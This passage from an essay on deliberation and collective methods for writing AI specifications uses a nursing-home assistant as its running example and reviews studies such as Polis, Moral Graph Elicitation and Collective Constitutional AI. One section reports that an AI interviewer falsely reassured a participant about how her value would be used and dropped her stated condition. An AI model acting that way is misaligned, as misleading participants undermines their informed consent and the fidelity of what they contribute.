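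In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the political theorist Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, which is keeping people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, which is admitting them but not taking them seriously. She argued that formal, general and unemotional speech is the habit of particular social groups, and that treating it as the only reasonable way to talk favours those groups. She wanted to make room for greeting, rhetoric and narrative as well. In an earlier essay she gave the example of wheelchair users who want their university to spend money on access. They can make their case best by describing an ordinary day there, since most of their listeners have never had to plan a route to a lecture.

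Many defenders of deliberation have accepted much of this criticism. John Dryzek, in *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), allows stories and rhetoric as long as they don't coerce anyone and they connect a particular case to something more general. He adds that storytelling can itself be coercive when a group expects its members to tell the approved story. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, concede that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, but they see this as a reason to design better forums. They cite studies in which participants learned facts, changed their views in response to evidence and became more tolerant of opponents. These studies are good evidence that deliberation isn't pointless, but they don't answer Sanders, because a group can learn a great deal on average while its most confident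 members decide what to recommend.

The decision rule seems to affect how much the stronger party dominates. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012), groups of five discussed how to distribute income. Outnumbered women spoke much less than men when the majority decided. The gap shrank when the group had to be unanimous, since needing everyone's agreement gives a group a reason to find out what its quiet members think.

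### Objections to consensus

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to consensus as a goal. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus is the temporary result of somebody's dominance and leaves something out. If people then describe a consensus as the result of reason, those it leaves out will look unreasonable when they complain. Mouffe would rather have institutions that turn enemies into adversaries, who go on fighting over the issue but accept each other's right to do so.

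The nursing home's most successful item illustrates her point. All three groups agreed that when the assistant sends staff a message, it should tell the resident what the message contains. This wording presupposes that the assistant sends messages. A resident who didn't want the assistant in her room at all can accept the item as an improvement, and the record will then list her among those who agreed.

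Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer replied to this kind of criticism in 2006 by distinguishing agreement on an outcome from agreement on which values and options are legitimate. They call the second kind meta-consensus. It lets the two sides keep disagreeing about the outcome, but not dismiss each other as unreasonable. Abma also drops the demand for consensus. She mostly follows Guba and Lincoln's procedure but aims at mutual understanding and acceptance. She regards remaining differences as useful because people learn from them, and her evaluations end with an agenda of controversies.

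This avoids a false consensus, but someone still has to configure the assistant, and if the groups don't agree, the managers will usually do it. Weaker parties may therefore want consensus more than stronger ones do. Scurr, Ganann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Public Participation in a Deliberative Dialogue*, studied a meeting between tenants of a subsidised housing complex in Ontario and the professionals who served them. When asked whether it was helpful to encourage consensus, the tenants gave an average rating of 4.46 out of 5, the highest of any group. The professionals did not value consensus highly. This was one meeting with 34 participants, but the difference makes sense because professionals can carry on as before without an agreement.

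The same holds in the nursing home's joint circle of five residents, four care workers and two managers. Residents outnumber staff in the home but have only five of the circle's eleven votes, and the care workers work for the managers. Under majority rule, the staff could outvote the residents on everything. Mouffe is right that an agreement may conceal a conflict, but here the requirement to agree is one of the few things that keep the residents from losing that conflict.

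### What happened in Dutch care

Dutch law requires care organisations to have client councils, which represent residents in discussions with management. Baur, Abma and Widdershoven (2010), in *Participation of marginalized groups in evaluation*, worked with such councils in an organisation that ran residential and nursing homes. They used dialogue to build mutual understanding, and aimed to strengthen the weaker groups in a way that the dominant ones would accept. Requiring that acceptance gives managers something close to a veto over the method, though it is realistic, because managers can end an evaluation they dislike. Even if the dialogue succeeds, managers may understand a council much better without changing more of their decisions in response.

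A national survey shows that client councils had little influence despite their legal rights. *Legal rights of client councils and their role in policy* (Zuidgeest, Luijkx and colleagues, 2011) reports a 2010 survey of 1,540 councils, of which 524 responded. Management needed the council's formal approval for any change on matters of daily life, including respectful treatment and privacy. Only 27% of the councils believed they had this right on treatment and privacy, while 41% thought they could only give advice and 24% thought management only had to inform them. Only one in four council members was a resident of a home. The councils that responded were probably more active than the others, so the situation across all councils may have been worse.

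*I Stand Alone* (Baur, Abma and Baart, 2012) describes how a resident lost influence within a team that was introducing new personal care files in a Dutch residential home. The team consisted of six members of staff, the resident and Baur. Baur observed its 13 meetings, interviewed members and afterwards led discussions about how they had worked together. The article presents the results as scenes from a play. Much of the dialogue is the researchers' paraphrase, but the team members read and approved the report on which the article is based.

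At the first meeting, the staff introduced themselves by name and job title. The resident, whom the article calls Mr De Graaf, introduced himself as number 151, because his recent fall in the garden was the 151st by a resident that year. The others laughed kindly, and after a second story the chair was keen to move on. Mr De Graaf later told the team about a woman he had seen waiting in her wheelchair in a cold hall outside the toilets. The chair explained that only a professional care worker could take her to the toilet, and that fetching one took time. This was correct, but it didn't answer Mr De Graaf's question, which was whether anyone should have to wait like that.

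Then his colleagues prepared a meeting without him, although he was supposed to help prepare it. After the chair asked for a client's view, he wrote fifteen questions about the care file and brought them to another meeting, but there was no time for them. He left the team, saying that he stood alone against seven professionals and had no influence.

Everyone involved seems to have meant well. Staff said afterwards that they had kept their disagreements to themselves because they didn't want to hurt him, so nobody ever argued with him properly. One staff member admitted that he had avoided distinguishing between people because he regarded everyone as equal. The team communicated more openly after the project, when the decisions had already been made.

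Baur and colleagues explain the failure with two terms from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The lifeworld is the shared meanings and values of everyday life, and the system is the administrative and economic arrangements that run an organisation. Mr De Graaf spoke in terms of the lifeworld, while the staff answered in terms of the system. Habermas also described an ideal discussion in which people convince one another by argument alone. Baur and colleagues side with his feminist critics on this point, because a meeting that admitted only arguments would have excluded most of what Mr De Graaf had to say. The explanation fits the scenes well, but some of the problems were more ordinary. The team had vague instructions, and nobody had agreed with Mr De Graaf on his role. Baur was also not a fully detached observer, since the care organisation funded the research and the staff came to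 see her as his advocate.

The same tension arose in Dutch psychiatry. Abma, Leyerzapf and Landeweer (2017), in *Responsive Evaluation in the Interference Zone Between System and Lifeworld*, describe a project in which policymakers wanted a monitoring instrument for closed wards, to protect patients' rights and prevent incidents. The evaluators gave people opportunities to tell stories and express emotions, so that the discussion would not be only about accountability, efficiency, control and safety. They report that people on the administrative side took up some everyday values, and that constructive conversations about good care followed. This was a gain in moral learning, but whether patients get any say over a monitoring instrument is a separate question. It would be the main question in the nursing home, since a manager can be moved by a resident's story and still leave the settings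 unchanged.

### Safeguards before and during the joint meeting

Mr De Graaf had no group to support him. In another Dutch project by the same researchers, seven women in a residential home first worked out among themselves how meals could be better. *The Taste Buddies* (Baur and Abma, 2011), named after the group, argues that partnership with staff has to start with this kind of discussion among residents, which political theorists call enclave deliberation. Guba and Lincoln's procedure already uses separate circles to collect concerns, but in the Dutch work the circles also let people find out that others share their concerns. A resident who thinks she is the only one who minds the messages is easier to persuade to drop her objection than one who has heard four neighbours say they mind too.

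Scurr and colleagues describe a smaller version. The tenants had their own two-hour orientation two weeks before the meeting, and a researcher who knew about tensions between tenants and service providers planned the seating. The organisers paid the tenants for their time. They also selected tenants with good communication skills, which is understandable but is what Sanders complained about.

Separate meetings have risks. People who lean the same way often become more extreme after talking to one another (group polarisation). A group of residents can also have its own strong and weak members, and the fifty who feel spied on could easily persuade the thirty who feel looked after to keep quiet for the sake of unity. The evaluator should therefore take both views from the residents' circle into the joint one, even if the majority would prefer to present only one.

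In the joint meeting, stories should come before arguments. Abma suggests that groups of people in the same position first exchange experiences, which the evaluator then introduces to other groups as stories. In the nursing home, the evaluator could read out, without names, how a resident's remark about being washed reached the care worker who washes her, and then how a man lay on the floor until morning. Neither story shows how often such things happen, so the figures have to follow. But managers who have heard the first story will know what the figure for "complaints about staff" refers to. Managers can also tell stories, and they may be better at it.

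Representatives also need a mandate. The head of a care unit had approached Mr De Graaf because he had shown an interest in how the home was run. No group of residents had chosen him or told him what to raise, so the team could treat each of his points as his own preoccupation. Before the joint meetings, the nursing home's residents could write down which points their five representatives must hold to, which they may trade, and which need the circle's approval first. If the mandate settled everything, the representatives couldn't change their minds and would have no reason to listen. Requiring them to go back to the circle before a major concession takes a week or so but still lets them learn from the meetings.

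If somebody still disagrees at the end, the record should include her objection in her own words, next to the item and just as prominently. Beside the agreed sentence about messages, the resident who never wanted the assistant could add, "I accept this while it is in my room. I would rather it weren't." This partly answers Mouffe, because the agreement no longer hides the conflict. The record can also say what would reopen the item, such as three residents asking for the device's removal. Dissenters should be able to stay anonymous, for the same reason as the conservatoire student.

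None of these measures makes an unwilling manager share power. For that, residents need something managers can't easily take back, such as a written commitment not to change certain settings without the residents' agreement, and somebody outside the home to complain to. The Dutch councils had a legal right of this kind and often didn't know it, so the home should give residents a list of the decisions that need their consent and read it aloud to those who can't read it. If the managers won't commit to anything, the evaluator should call the exercise a consultation, so that residents can decide whether it is worth their time.

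### Counting rules that protect smaller groups

At the end of the Ontario meeting, participants voted by putting coloured dots on their favourite solutions, with a different colour for each type of participant. Anyone could see whether a solution was popular with tenants or only with professionals, which a simple total would have hidden. Polis, an online platform known for its use in public consultations in Taiwan, makes a similar distinction for thousands of people. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software then sorts participants into a few groups based on their votes, without information about who they are.

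To find statements with support across the groups, Polis calculates what its developers call group-aware consensus. It takes the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares:

score = (agreement rate in group 1) × (agreement rate in group 2) × …

With two groups, this is the chance that both would agree if one picked a person at random from each.

Suppose the two groups are 80 residents and the 20 care workers who work nights, and they vote on three statements. Under Statement A, the assistant should never pass anything on without asking. Under Statement B, it should pass something on without asking only if a resident is hurt or can't get up. Under Statement C, it should ask first except in an emergency.

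| Statement | Residents who agree (of 80) | Night workers who agree (of 20) | Pooled agreement | Product of the two rates | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| C | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 | 0.40 |

If all 100 votes count together, A beats B by 76% to 60%, because 72 residents and 4 night workers support it. Multiplying the two groups' support rates instead makes B the winner, by 0.36 to 0.18. The residents' strong support for A can't make up for its rejection by four in five night workers.

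Another rule scores each statement only by its support in the group that likes it least. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) uses this rule to represent bridging algorithms, which look for statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. The two rules often give the same answer, but they rank B and C differently. C scores slightly higher under the product, because support from 95% of residents makes up for support from only 40% of night workers. B scores much higher under the minimum. A home that wants no group to live under a rule most of its members reject should use the minimum.

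Both rules protect small groups, but small groups are not always weak. The smallest group in the nursing home is its five managers. Suppose residents, care workers and managers count as three groups, and 72 of the 80 residents, 32 of the 40 care workers and no managers support a statement. That is 83% of everybody. Polis adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each group's votes, so that a tiny group can't produce a zero, and the score is then 73/82 × 33/42 × 1/7 ≈ 0.10. A second statement, supported by 40 residents, 20 care workers and 3 managers, has 50% support overall but scores 41/82 × 21/42 × 4/7 ≈ 0.14, so it ranks above the first because none of the five managers supported the first.

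So whoever defines the groups largely decides whom the rule protects. Polis avoids that choice by grouping people according to their votes, but five managers among 125 people are unlikely to form their own group. The six residents who speak the main language poorly would not form one either, unless they voted alike and differently from everyone else. Because the statements are in that language, these residents might pass on most of them, and the data would then contain little about their views.

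Rules that reward broad agreement also reward statements that nobody could object to. "Staff should treat residents with respect" would score almost perfectly but give the assistant no guidance on falls. Hafid and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can obscure disagreement and drop minority views, and they compare it with rules that aim for a representative set of statements. One requirement for such a set is justified representation. If n people vote and the organiser selects k statements, then in every group of at least n/k people who all approve a common statement, at least one member must approve a selected statement.

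With 125 people and five statements, the requirement protects groups of 25 or more. To protect the six residents, the home would have to select at least 21 statements, since 125/21 is just under 6. Even then, the list meets the requirement if one of the six approves one statement on it. Hafid and colleagues also test a stricter version, which assigns each selected statement about the same number of people.

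The researchers tested the rules on votes from online discussions about protest in the United States. On the divisive questions, rules based on justified representation generally left the fewest people without any selected statement they approved of, at least when the selection was very small. Picking the statements with the most approvals did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse. Bridging fell in between and required knowing each participant's political leaning. Many of the votes were a model's estimates based on the votes people cast, but the pattern held in a second data set without such estimates. Nobody used the selections in a live discussion, so the results don't show whether participants would have felt represented.

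The two kinds of rule suit different stages. The agenda for the joint meeting needs to include something that each sizeable group cares about, and the home can add the concerns of the six by hand. Agreement across groups matters more when choosing rules that everybody will have to live with. Anthropic used group-aware consensus for this second purpose in its Collective Constitutional AI project.

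### Language models as mediators and summarisers

Some of the evaluator's influence comes from writing every summary herself. A program with no stake in the nursing home could write them instead. The best-known early attempt at this is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Several people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The participants criticised the winning statement in writing, and the system used their criticisms to produce a revised one.

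In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements incorporated minority objections while still respecting the majority's position. The comparison with human mediators is less impressive than it sounds because they were fellow participants picked for the task, not professionals. The participants also never spoke to one another, so they could endorse a well-written statement without learning why anyone disagreed with them. A system that looks for the statement most people will endorse is also likely to favor wording that each side can read in its own way.

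A more basic problem with a summary for an evaluator or a developer is that it may underrepresent minority voices. Hafid and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues found this in language models' summaries of deliberations. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. If each of the home's 125 people makes one comment, the six residents account for 4.8% of the comments, or about half a sentence in a ten-sentence summary. Even a proportional summary could therefore leave them out by rounding. The evaluator can ask for a separate list of every concern that only a few people raised and check it against the original comments, but this takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

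Enríquez and colleagues know about this finding and call the preservation of minority views a difficult requirement. They still want language models to summarise and cluster contributions in place of teams of facilitators, arguing that this supports people's judgement rather than replacing it. But summarising involves judgement, and a language model can lose the meaning of "it tells on me" as easily as an evaluator can.

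Language models bring culturally specific categories to a conversation, and people from other cultures notice. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 316 people in the United States and 289 in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua talk to a chatbot about subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and genetically modified crops. Each conversation lasted 10 to 15 rounds in the participant's native language. Some participants talked to a version that presented the pros and cons seen by people in their own country or another, while others talked to a version that stuck to one opinion. Participants answered questions measuring their intercultural empathy before and after the conversation.

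Among Americans, the version that presented several views was associated with greater empathy only indirectly, through enjoyment of the conversation or satisfaction with the bot. The researchers found no such effect among Latin Americans, who were more likely than Americans to say the bot lacked cultural knowledge and was disrespectful. A Brazilian participant said its answer about modified crops read like an essay for the national school-leaving exam.

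Villanueva and colleagues think that the model's limited knowledge of Latin America explains the difference. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving people a better-informed bot. Participants also reported their satisfaction in the same survey as their empathy, so more empathetic people may simply have been easier to please. The model was a version of Llama, and newer ones may well have better knowledge of Brazil. The remark about the exam essay points to a problem that more facts may not solve. The researchers had told the model to present perspectives from the participant's own country, and it gave a Brazilian participant an outsider's orderly summary of what Brazilians think.

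A mediating model in the nursing home could make the same mistake. If asked to present the residents' view to the managers, it would probably write about dignity, autonomy and privacy. These terms come from professional ethics and the managers' own training courses, so the managers would find it easy to agree. The residents' circle should see the text before the managers do and be able to strike out any word its members wouldn't use. The home should also find out who supplied the model and wrote its instructions, since the company that sells the assistant would be an awkward choice of mediator.

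## Turning agreements and disagreements into a specification

After the residents, care workers and managers finish negotiating, someone has to turn their record into instructions that the assistant can follow. Much can change in that step, as one remark shows. The resident who said that the assistant tells on her had explained, "I said she scrubs too hard, and by breakfast she knew."

### One remark, from quotation to test

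| Step | Text | Who chose the words | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "I said she scrubs too hard, and by breakfast she knew." | The resident | Her tone of voice |
| Value | "Residents can complain about a care worker without that worker finding out." | The evaluator | Her feeling that the assistant betrayed her, and the rough washing itself |
| Rule | "If a resident complains about a care worker, send the complaint to the deputy manager and nobody else." | A manager and the firm that configures the assistant | Her say in whether anyone hears about it |
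| Test prompt | "I want to complain about Anna. She was rough with me in the shower." The assistant passes if only the deputy manager gets a message. | A software tester | All the residents who grumble without announcing a complaint |

Each step is reasonable, but the assistant could pass the test and still serve the resident badly. She was telling the assistant about her morning and hadn't meant to lodge a complaint. The evaluator introduced the word "complain", and the manager then based a procedure on it.

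Some of these losses are necessary. A rule that must also cover a resident whose tea was cold can't mention scrubbing. But people should be able to find out where a loss occurred. In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues point out that designers usually decide what a stated value means, even in methods that consult the people affected. They want those people to define it themselves, and they want a record linking each value to design decisions and to what the system does. They argue for these requirements but don't test them on a system.

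If the home keeps the four texts together, the resident can point to the word she objects to. The rule might then become: "If a resident criticises a care worker, ask whether she wants anyone to hear about it, and who. If she may have been injured, tell the deputy manager anyway, and tell the resident that you have." The exception comes from the evaluator, who knows that rough handling can be abuse, and the record should name her as the source of the exception. The tester can also use lines from the interviews, such as "That Anna would take the skin off you", as new prompts.

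### Who names the value

In the nursing home, the evaluator named the value. Researchers at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, did the same when they developed a method for Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with dangerous flare-ups. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a questionnaire and three sensors, then advises the patient what to do. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, 2025) describes two workshops about what that advice should be.

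In the first, three TNO colleagues looked at three illustrated scenarios, based on an earlier discussion with health professionals and two patients, and said how the app should behave. They debated, for instance, whether it should send smokers to the doctor more often than non-smokers. They found it hard to name values and mostly gave examples, which the facilitator translated into value terms and checked with them where possible. The researchers sorted everything into ten values, including patient autonomy, fairness and tradition.

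They then picked three values (autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare) and used the research literature to break them down into measurable factors such as pain and stress. In the second workshop, a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD received these factors on cards. Each picked out the relevant cards and then chose a personal top three. The group agreed on a joint top three and placed them along an arrow, with wider gaps for bigger differences in importance.

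Each factor had a scale from 1 to 5. The participants put one or more coloured poker chips on every level to show which advice would be acceptable there: green for care at home without medication, yellow for taking medication, and red for contacting a professional that day. Finally, they discussed how the factors interact and which exceptions to make, for example in a pandemic.

The outside view shaped nearly all the materials, but the researchers had also provided blank cards. Participants used one to add shortness of breath, because pain matters less in COPD. The list of factors from the literature search had omitted shortness of breath, the disease's most familiar symptom. Nobody had prepared a scale for it, so the group used the one for urgency.

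When factors pointed to different advice, the participants chose the most serious advice. This is cautious, but it sends more people to the doctor. If each of three factors alone led to advice to see a professional in 10% of cases, and they varied independently, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of cases. The group also refused to let staff shortages limit the advice, though it noted that shortages were uncommon in COPD care and that it might answer differently if they were common.

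The study had six participants, half of them from the researchers' own institute, which is enough to show that people can do the exercise but not what patients want. Ziegfeld and colleagues leave open how to turn the results into a mathematical model. They also report the outcome inconsistently, including lifestyle in the final three factors in one passage and excluding it in another.

A language model can interview far more people. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. They call their method Moral Graph Elicitation. Each participant chose one of three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what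 weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

The interviewer asks what people pay attention to when they make such choices. It keeps what they consider part of living well and drops what only serves another purpose. The result is a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a few things to attend to. The card is more informative than a word like "honesty", which one person may take to mean admitting doubts about the evidence and another may take to mean speaking from the heart.

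Before showing a participant her new card, the program looks for an existing card with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, it shows her that card instead. Afterwards, 95% of those asked said the merged card represented them well.

One published interview shows how a participant's condition on a value can be lost. She answered a question about abortion by writing that the girl should do what Jesus wants and that abortion is murder. After several questions about her own life, the program offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because she thought encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would be encouraging a lie. The program replied that the card would guide only conversations with her. She repeated, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the program thanked her for submitting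 her value.

The card shown in the interview doesn't contain her condition. The reassurance was also misleading, since the project was collecting values for a model that everyone would use. A developer may have good reasons not to build a chatbot that supports only one religion, but the developer should reject her condition openly and record the rejection, instead of letting the interviewer persuade her to set it aside.

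### Which values make the list

Participants can also write the statements themselves. In 2023, for Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had a representative sample of Americans use Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The two organisations then trained a version of Claude on the principles with the broadest support, measured by the group-aware scores described earlier. The organisers brought in their own view when they supplied statements to start the discussion and when they turned the results into training instructions.

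Klingefjord and colleagues found that the 2023 project's results showed the usual tendency to favor vague statements, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". They reran the voting procedure twice with 300 Americans each time, and participants rated Moral Graph Elicitation higher on every question related to legitimacy. However, Klingefjord and colleagues invented Moral Graph Elicitation. Also, someone who has just talked about her own life for fifteen minutes will probably feel better represented than someone who has clicked through statements, whatever is done with the results.

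CIP's *Community Models* describes a later version for smaller groups. Members propose principles and vote on them, and only those with high support in every opinion group enter the constitution. For each question, the model drafts an answer using the constitution, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. The constitution is easy to change because the model is not retrained, but the model itself judges whether its draft complies.

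Three of the groups that tried it were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners had a worry much like the nursing home residents', because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents. Their constitution told the model always to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this, which is plausible, although CIP didn't ask any.

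All three groups finished a constitution, but members then made little use of the chatbots. CIP concludes that a personal chatbot was the wrong application, since anyone can tell an ordinary one what they need. It now recommends the approach for systems that individuals can't control, such as hospital triage. The nursing home's assistant is such a system, because residents can't use prompts to change who reads the messages. CIP also found that people easily agreed on being fair or respectful but struggled to say what that would mean in an answer, so it suggests starting from cases where current models fail.

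Moral Graph Elicitation selects values by participants' judgments of which are wiser, not by popularity. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a person moves from one value to another and explains what she has learned. Participants read three such stories and say whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority agrees for a given context, such as advising someone in distress, the program draws an arrow from the first value's card to the second's. The study produced 85 cards and 100 arrows.

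PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, then finds the winners. It treats an arrow as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from cards that are themselves well recommended. In its usual form, with N cards, the score of a card is:

score = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (the shares it receives from other cards)

A card divides its score equally among the cards that its arrows point to. If it has no outgoing arrows, it divides its score among all N cards.

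Suppose the nursing home has four cards for messages at night. Participants judge "ask before telling" wiser than both "keep staff informed" and "keep families informed", and they judge "tell only people who will help" wiser than "ask before telling". The two cards about keeping people informed score 0.13 each, "ask before telling" scores 0.34, and "tell only people who will help" scores 0.41. The top card wins with one arrow pointing to it, although "ask before telling" has two. Nobody compared the top card directly with either card about keeping people informed.

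This helps values that few people think of but many recognise as better. In the abortion case, the card "Informed Autonomy", which women who had had or considered an abortion expressed most often, rose in the ranking as more people took part. It slipped slightly when Klingefjord and colleagues counted only direct votes. This is one card on one topic, so it is weak evidence that the method finds expertise in general.

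The stories are the weakest part, because GPT-4 writes them to make the change look like progress. A fairer test would also show participants a story in which the change goes the other way and see whether they agreed with that too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people and say this needs more research.

They also describe their main figure on acceptance in two different ways. They report that 89% of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position, but elsewhere they cite the same 89% as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The second claim is much stronger, because a resident can find it fair that her card came third and still prefer it.

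In another check, participants chose cards others had written for the same request 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different request 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could equally mean that many cards are so agreeable that people would choose them for almost any request.

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) propose Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that involves no vote. It builds on an older technique that infers principles from people's choices between two answers, and adds the reasons they gave. In one of their examples, a user writes nonsense words to a chatbot. An evaluator prefers the longer of two polite replies because the other asked for the question "in English", which seemed dismissive. A program given only the choice might infer instead that people like detail.

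A language model turns such reasons into candidate principles. It does the same with general statements that people in another survey wrote about how AI should behave. Software groups similar candidates, and the model summarises the five nearest the centre of each group. The principles from the two sources then go through separate selections.

For principles drawn from reasons, a language model uses each principle to predict which answer people preferred, or marks it as irrelevant. The score is:

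score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in all 8 of its relevant cases scores 8/17 ≈ 0.47, while one that is right in 600 of 1,000 scores 600/1,009 ≈ 0.59. A rule about what to do when a resident is choking would score low for this reason.

The general statements are meant to make up for this. The software ranks them by how close together the candidates in a group are, which Bell and colleagues use as a rough substitute for consensus. But closeness measures similar wording, so three people who use nearly the same phrase can outrank three hundred who express a shared concern in different ways. One survey participant listed user privacy among the most important principles, but none of the ten principles in the final constitution mentions it.

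Of 51 people who compared that constitution with one from the older technique, 41 preferred the first for themselves and 10 preferred the second. The group also rated the first better on moral grounding, coherence and likely acceptance. But when another 50 people judged principles from both constitutions one at a time, the differences were small, and the older technique's principles scored slightly higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that the quality of a constitution depends on more than the quality of its individual principles.

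I'd be wary of crediting the reasons with the result, since the new constitution also drew on the general statements.

The older technique's constitution dealt almost entirely with style, such as clear paragraphs and detailed answers, and all 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new technique's. To test whether reasons help, researchers would need two constitutions built from the same sources, one with the reasons and one without. Bell and colleagues describe their results as candidates that the people concerned still have to discuss and ratify, because none of the people whose words were used have seen the resulting principles.

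### Who writes the rules

A list of values doesn't specify what the assistant should do. *Chain of Alignment* divides the work of deciding this between the public, which sets the aims, and experts, who write rules to achieve them. The study covered three kinds of mental-health question, from requests for information to emergencies.

About 300 Americans first proposed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Around ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted everyone else's votes. The researchers kept the statements with more than roughly 50% support in the demographic group that liked them least, and had GPT-4 condense them into aims. Seven mental-health experts reworded the aims, and a second group of about 300 people voted on them. The researchers kept an aim if more than 75% of all voters and more than 66% of the group that liked it least supported it.

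*Chain of Alignment* calls these thresholds somewhat arbitrary, but they can matter a lot in a small group. If the nursing home's five managers counted as a group, an aim would need support from four of them, so any two managers could block it.

The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each aim. A rule's weight for one aim is the share of experts who expect it to help minus the share who expect it to hurt. If five of seven say "help" and one says "hurt", the weight is 5/7 − 1/7 ≈ 0.57. Its overall weight is the average of these weights across all aims. A rule that everyone considers essential to one of 18 aims and irrelevant to the rest therefore gets only 1/18 ≈ 0.06.

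Finally, a language model grades how well an answer follows each applicable rule, from −1 to 1, and the answer's score is the weighted average of these grades. On 65 test answers, the scores correlated closely with experts' ratings (0.84). Support for the sets of aims ranged from 96% to 98%, but the public never voted on the rules.

This division of labour works well for predictions, such as whether a breathing exercise will calm someone, but less well for aims like making the user feel validated. One of the experts' rules was to highlight the user's strengths, for example by calling it commendable to seek help. Some people would find that validating and others patronising, and users are better judges of this than experts.

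Averaging also lets good behaviour make up for bad. An answer that perfectly follows four of five equally weighted rules and breaks the fifth scores (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, even if the fifth rule was to keep a resident's remark from Anna. Under the TNO group's approach, the most serious warning decides the result, so that one breach would outweigh the four rules followed. Averaging suits rules about tone but not rules about who receives a message, which must be met regardless of the other scores.

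| Method | What participants supply | Where the outside view enters | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNO workshops | Examples, extra factors, acceptable advice | Naming values, choosing factors and scales | Group agreement; the most serious advice wins |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements and votes | Opening statements, wording for training | Support across opinion groups |
| Community Models | Principles and votes | The model's reading of the principles | High support in every opinion group |
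| Moral Graph Elicitation | Interviews and judgements of wisdom | Definition of a value, interviewer, stories | Majority votes, then PageRank |
| Chain of Alignment | Aims and votes | Rewording of aims, all rules | Two thresholds, then experts' weights |
| Grounded Constitutional AI | Reasons and general statements | Summaries and scoring | Predictive accuracy or similarity |

### What to write when people still disagree

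Klingefjord and colleagues handle conflict by looking for a value behind a slogan, assigning conflicting values to different contexts, or finding a third value that balances the two. If these methods fail, they leave the conflict out, which they did in about 4% of cases. Looking for a value behind a slogan can erase a real disagreement. The participant who called abortion murder ended up in a part of the graph whose winning card stressed the girl's own conscience and her personal relationship with her faith, which may be good advice but isn't what the participant said.

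In the nursing home, the groups still disagree about whether the night nurse should be told about a fall if the resident is unhurt and wants it kept quiet. The home could write a conditional rule, as it did when it agreed that the nurse should be told about injuries. Such a rule is defensible if both sides accept that the condition captures the difference that matters, and if the assistant can recognise it. An assistant that often misunderstands the six residents who speak the main language poorly will also miss their injuries, so the home would have to fix that first. Each added yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of cases to test, so three conditions produce 8 cases and six produce 64.

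Another option is to let each resident choose a setting, which is reasonable when the consequences fall mainly on her, she understands them and she can change her mind. But if 60 of the 80 residents never touch the setting, whoever chose the default has decided for them, so it would be better to ask each resident when she moves in. The care workers also need a promise that nobody will blame them for a fall they could not have known about.

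When a developer's general rule doesn't fit a particular home, a local exception can be fairer than a compromise that suits nobody. The exception should have a local reason, the agreement of the people it disadvantages, and an end date. For example, a home with a flu outbreak might let the assistant report coughs for six weeks. An exception that lets managers stop telling residents about messages "for operational reasons" would abolish the rule.

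Recording an open question is the honest choice when more experience might settle it or when waiting does little harm. Leaving the question open is harder to defend if the interim setting favours one side. The participants should choose that setting at the start, and the entry has to state it along with both positions and a review date. Herrmann and colleagues similarly want designers to document compromises and whose views they reflect.

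If the specification doesn't address a question, the model will default to patterns from its training. In effect, the developer decides without having heard the dispute. This is acceptable when nobody would object to any likely behaviour, as with whether the assistant says good morning first. It can even be preferable where a rule would make the assistant sound mechanical, as when a resident is crying. It isn't acceptable for the question about falls, because both sides care about the answer and neither could find it in the specification.

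### Stories or short rules

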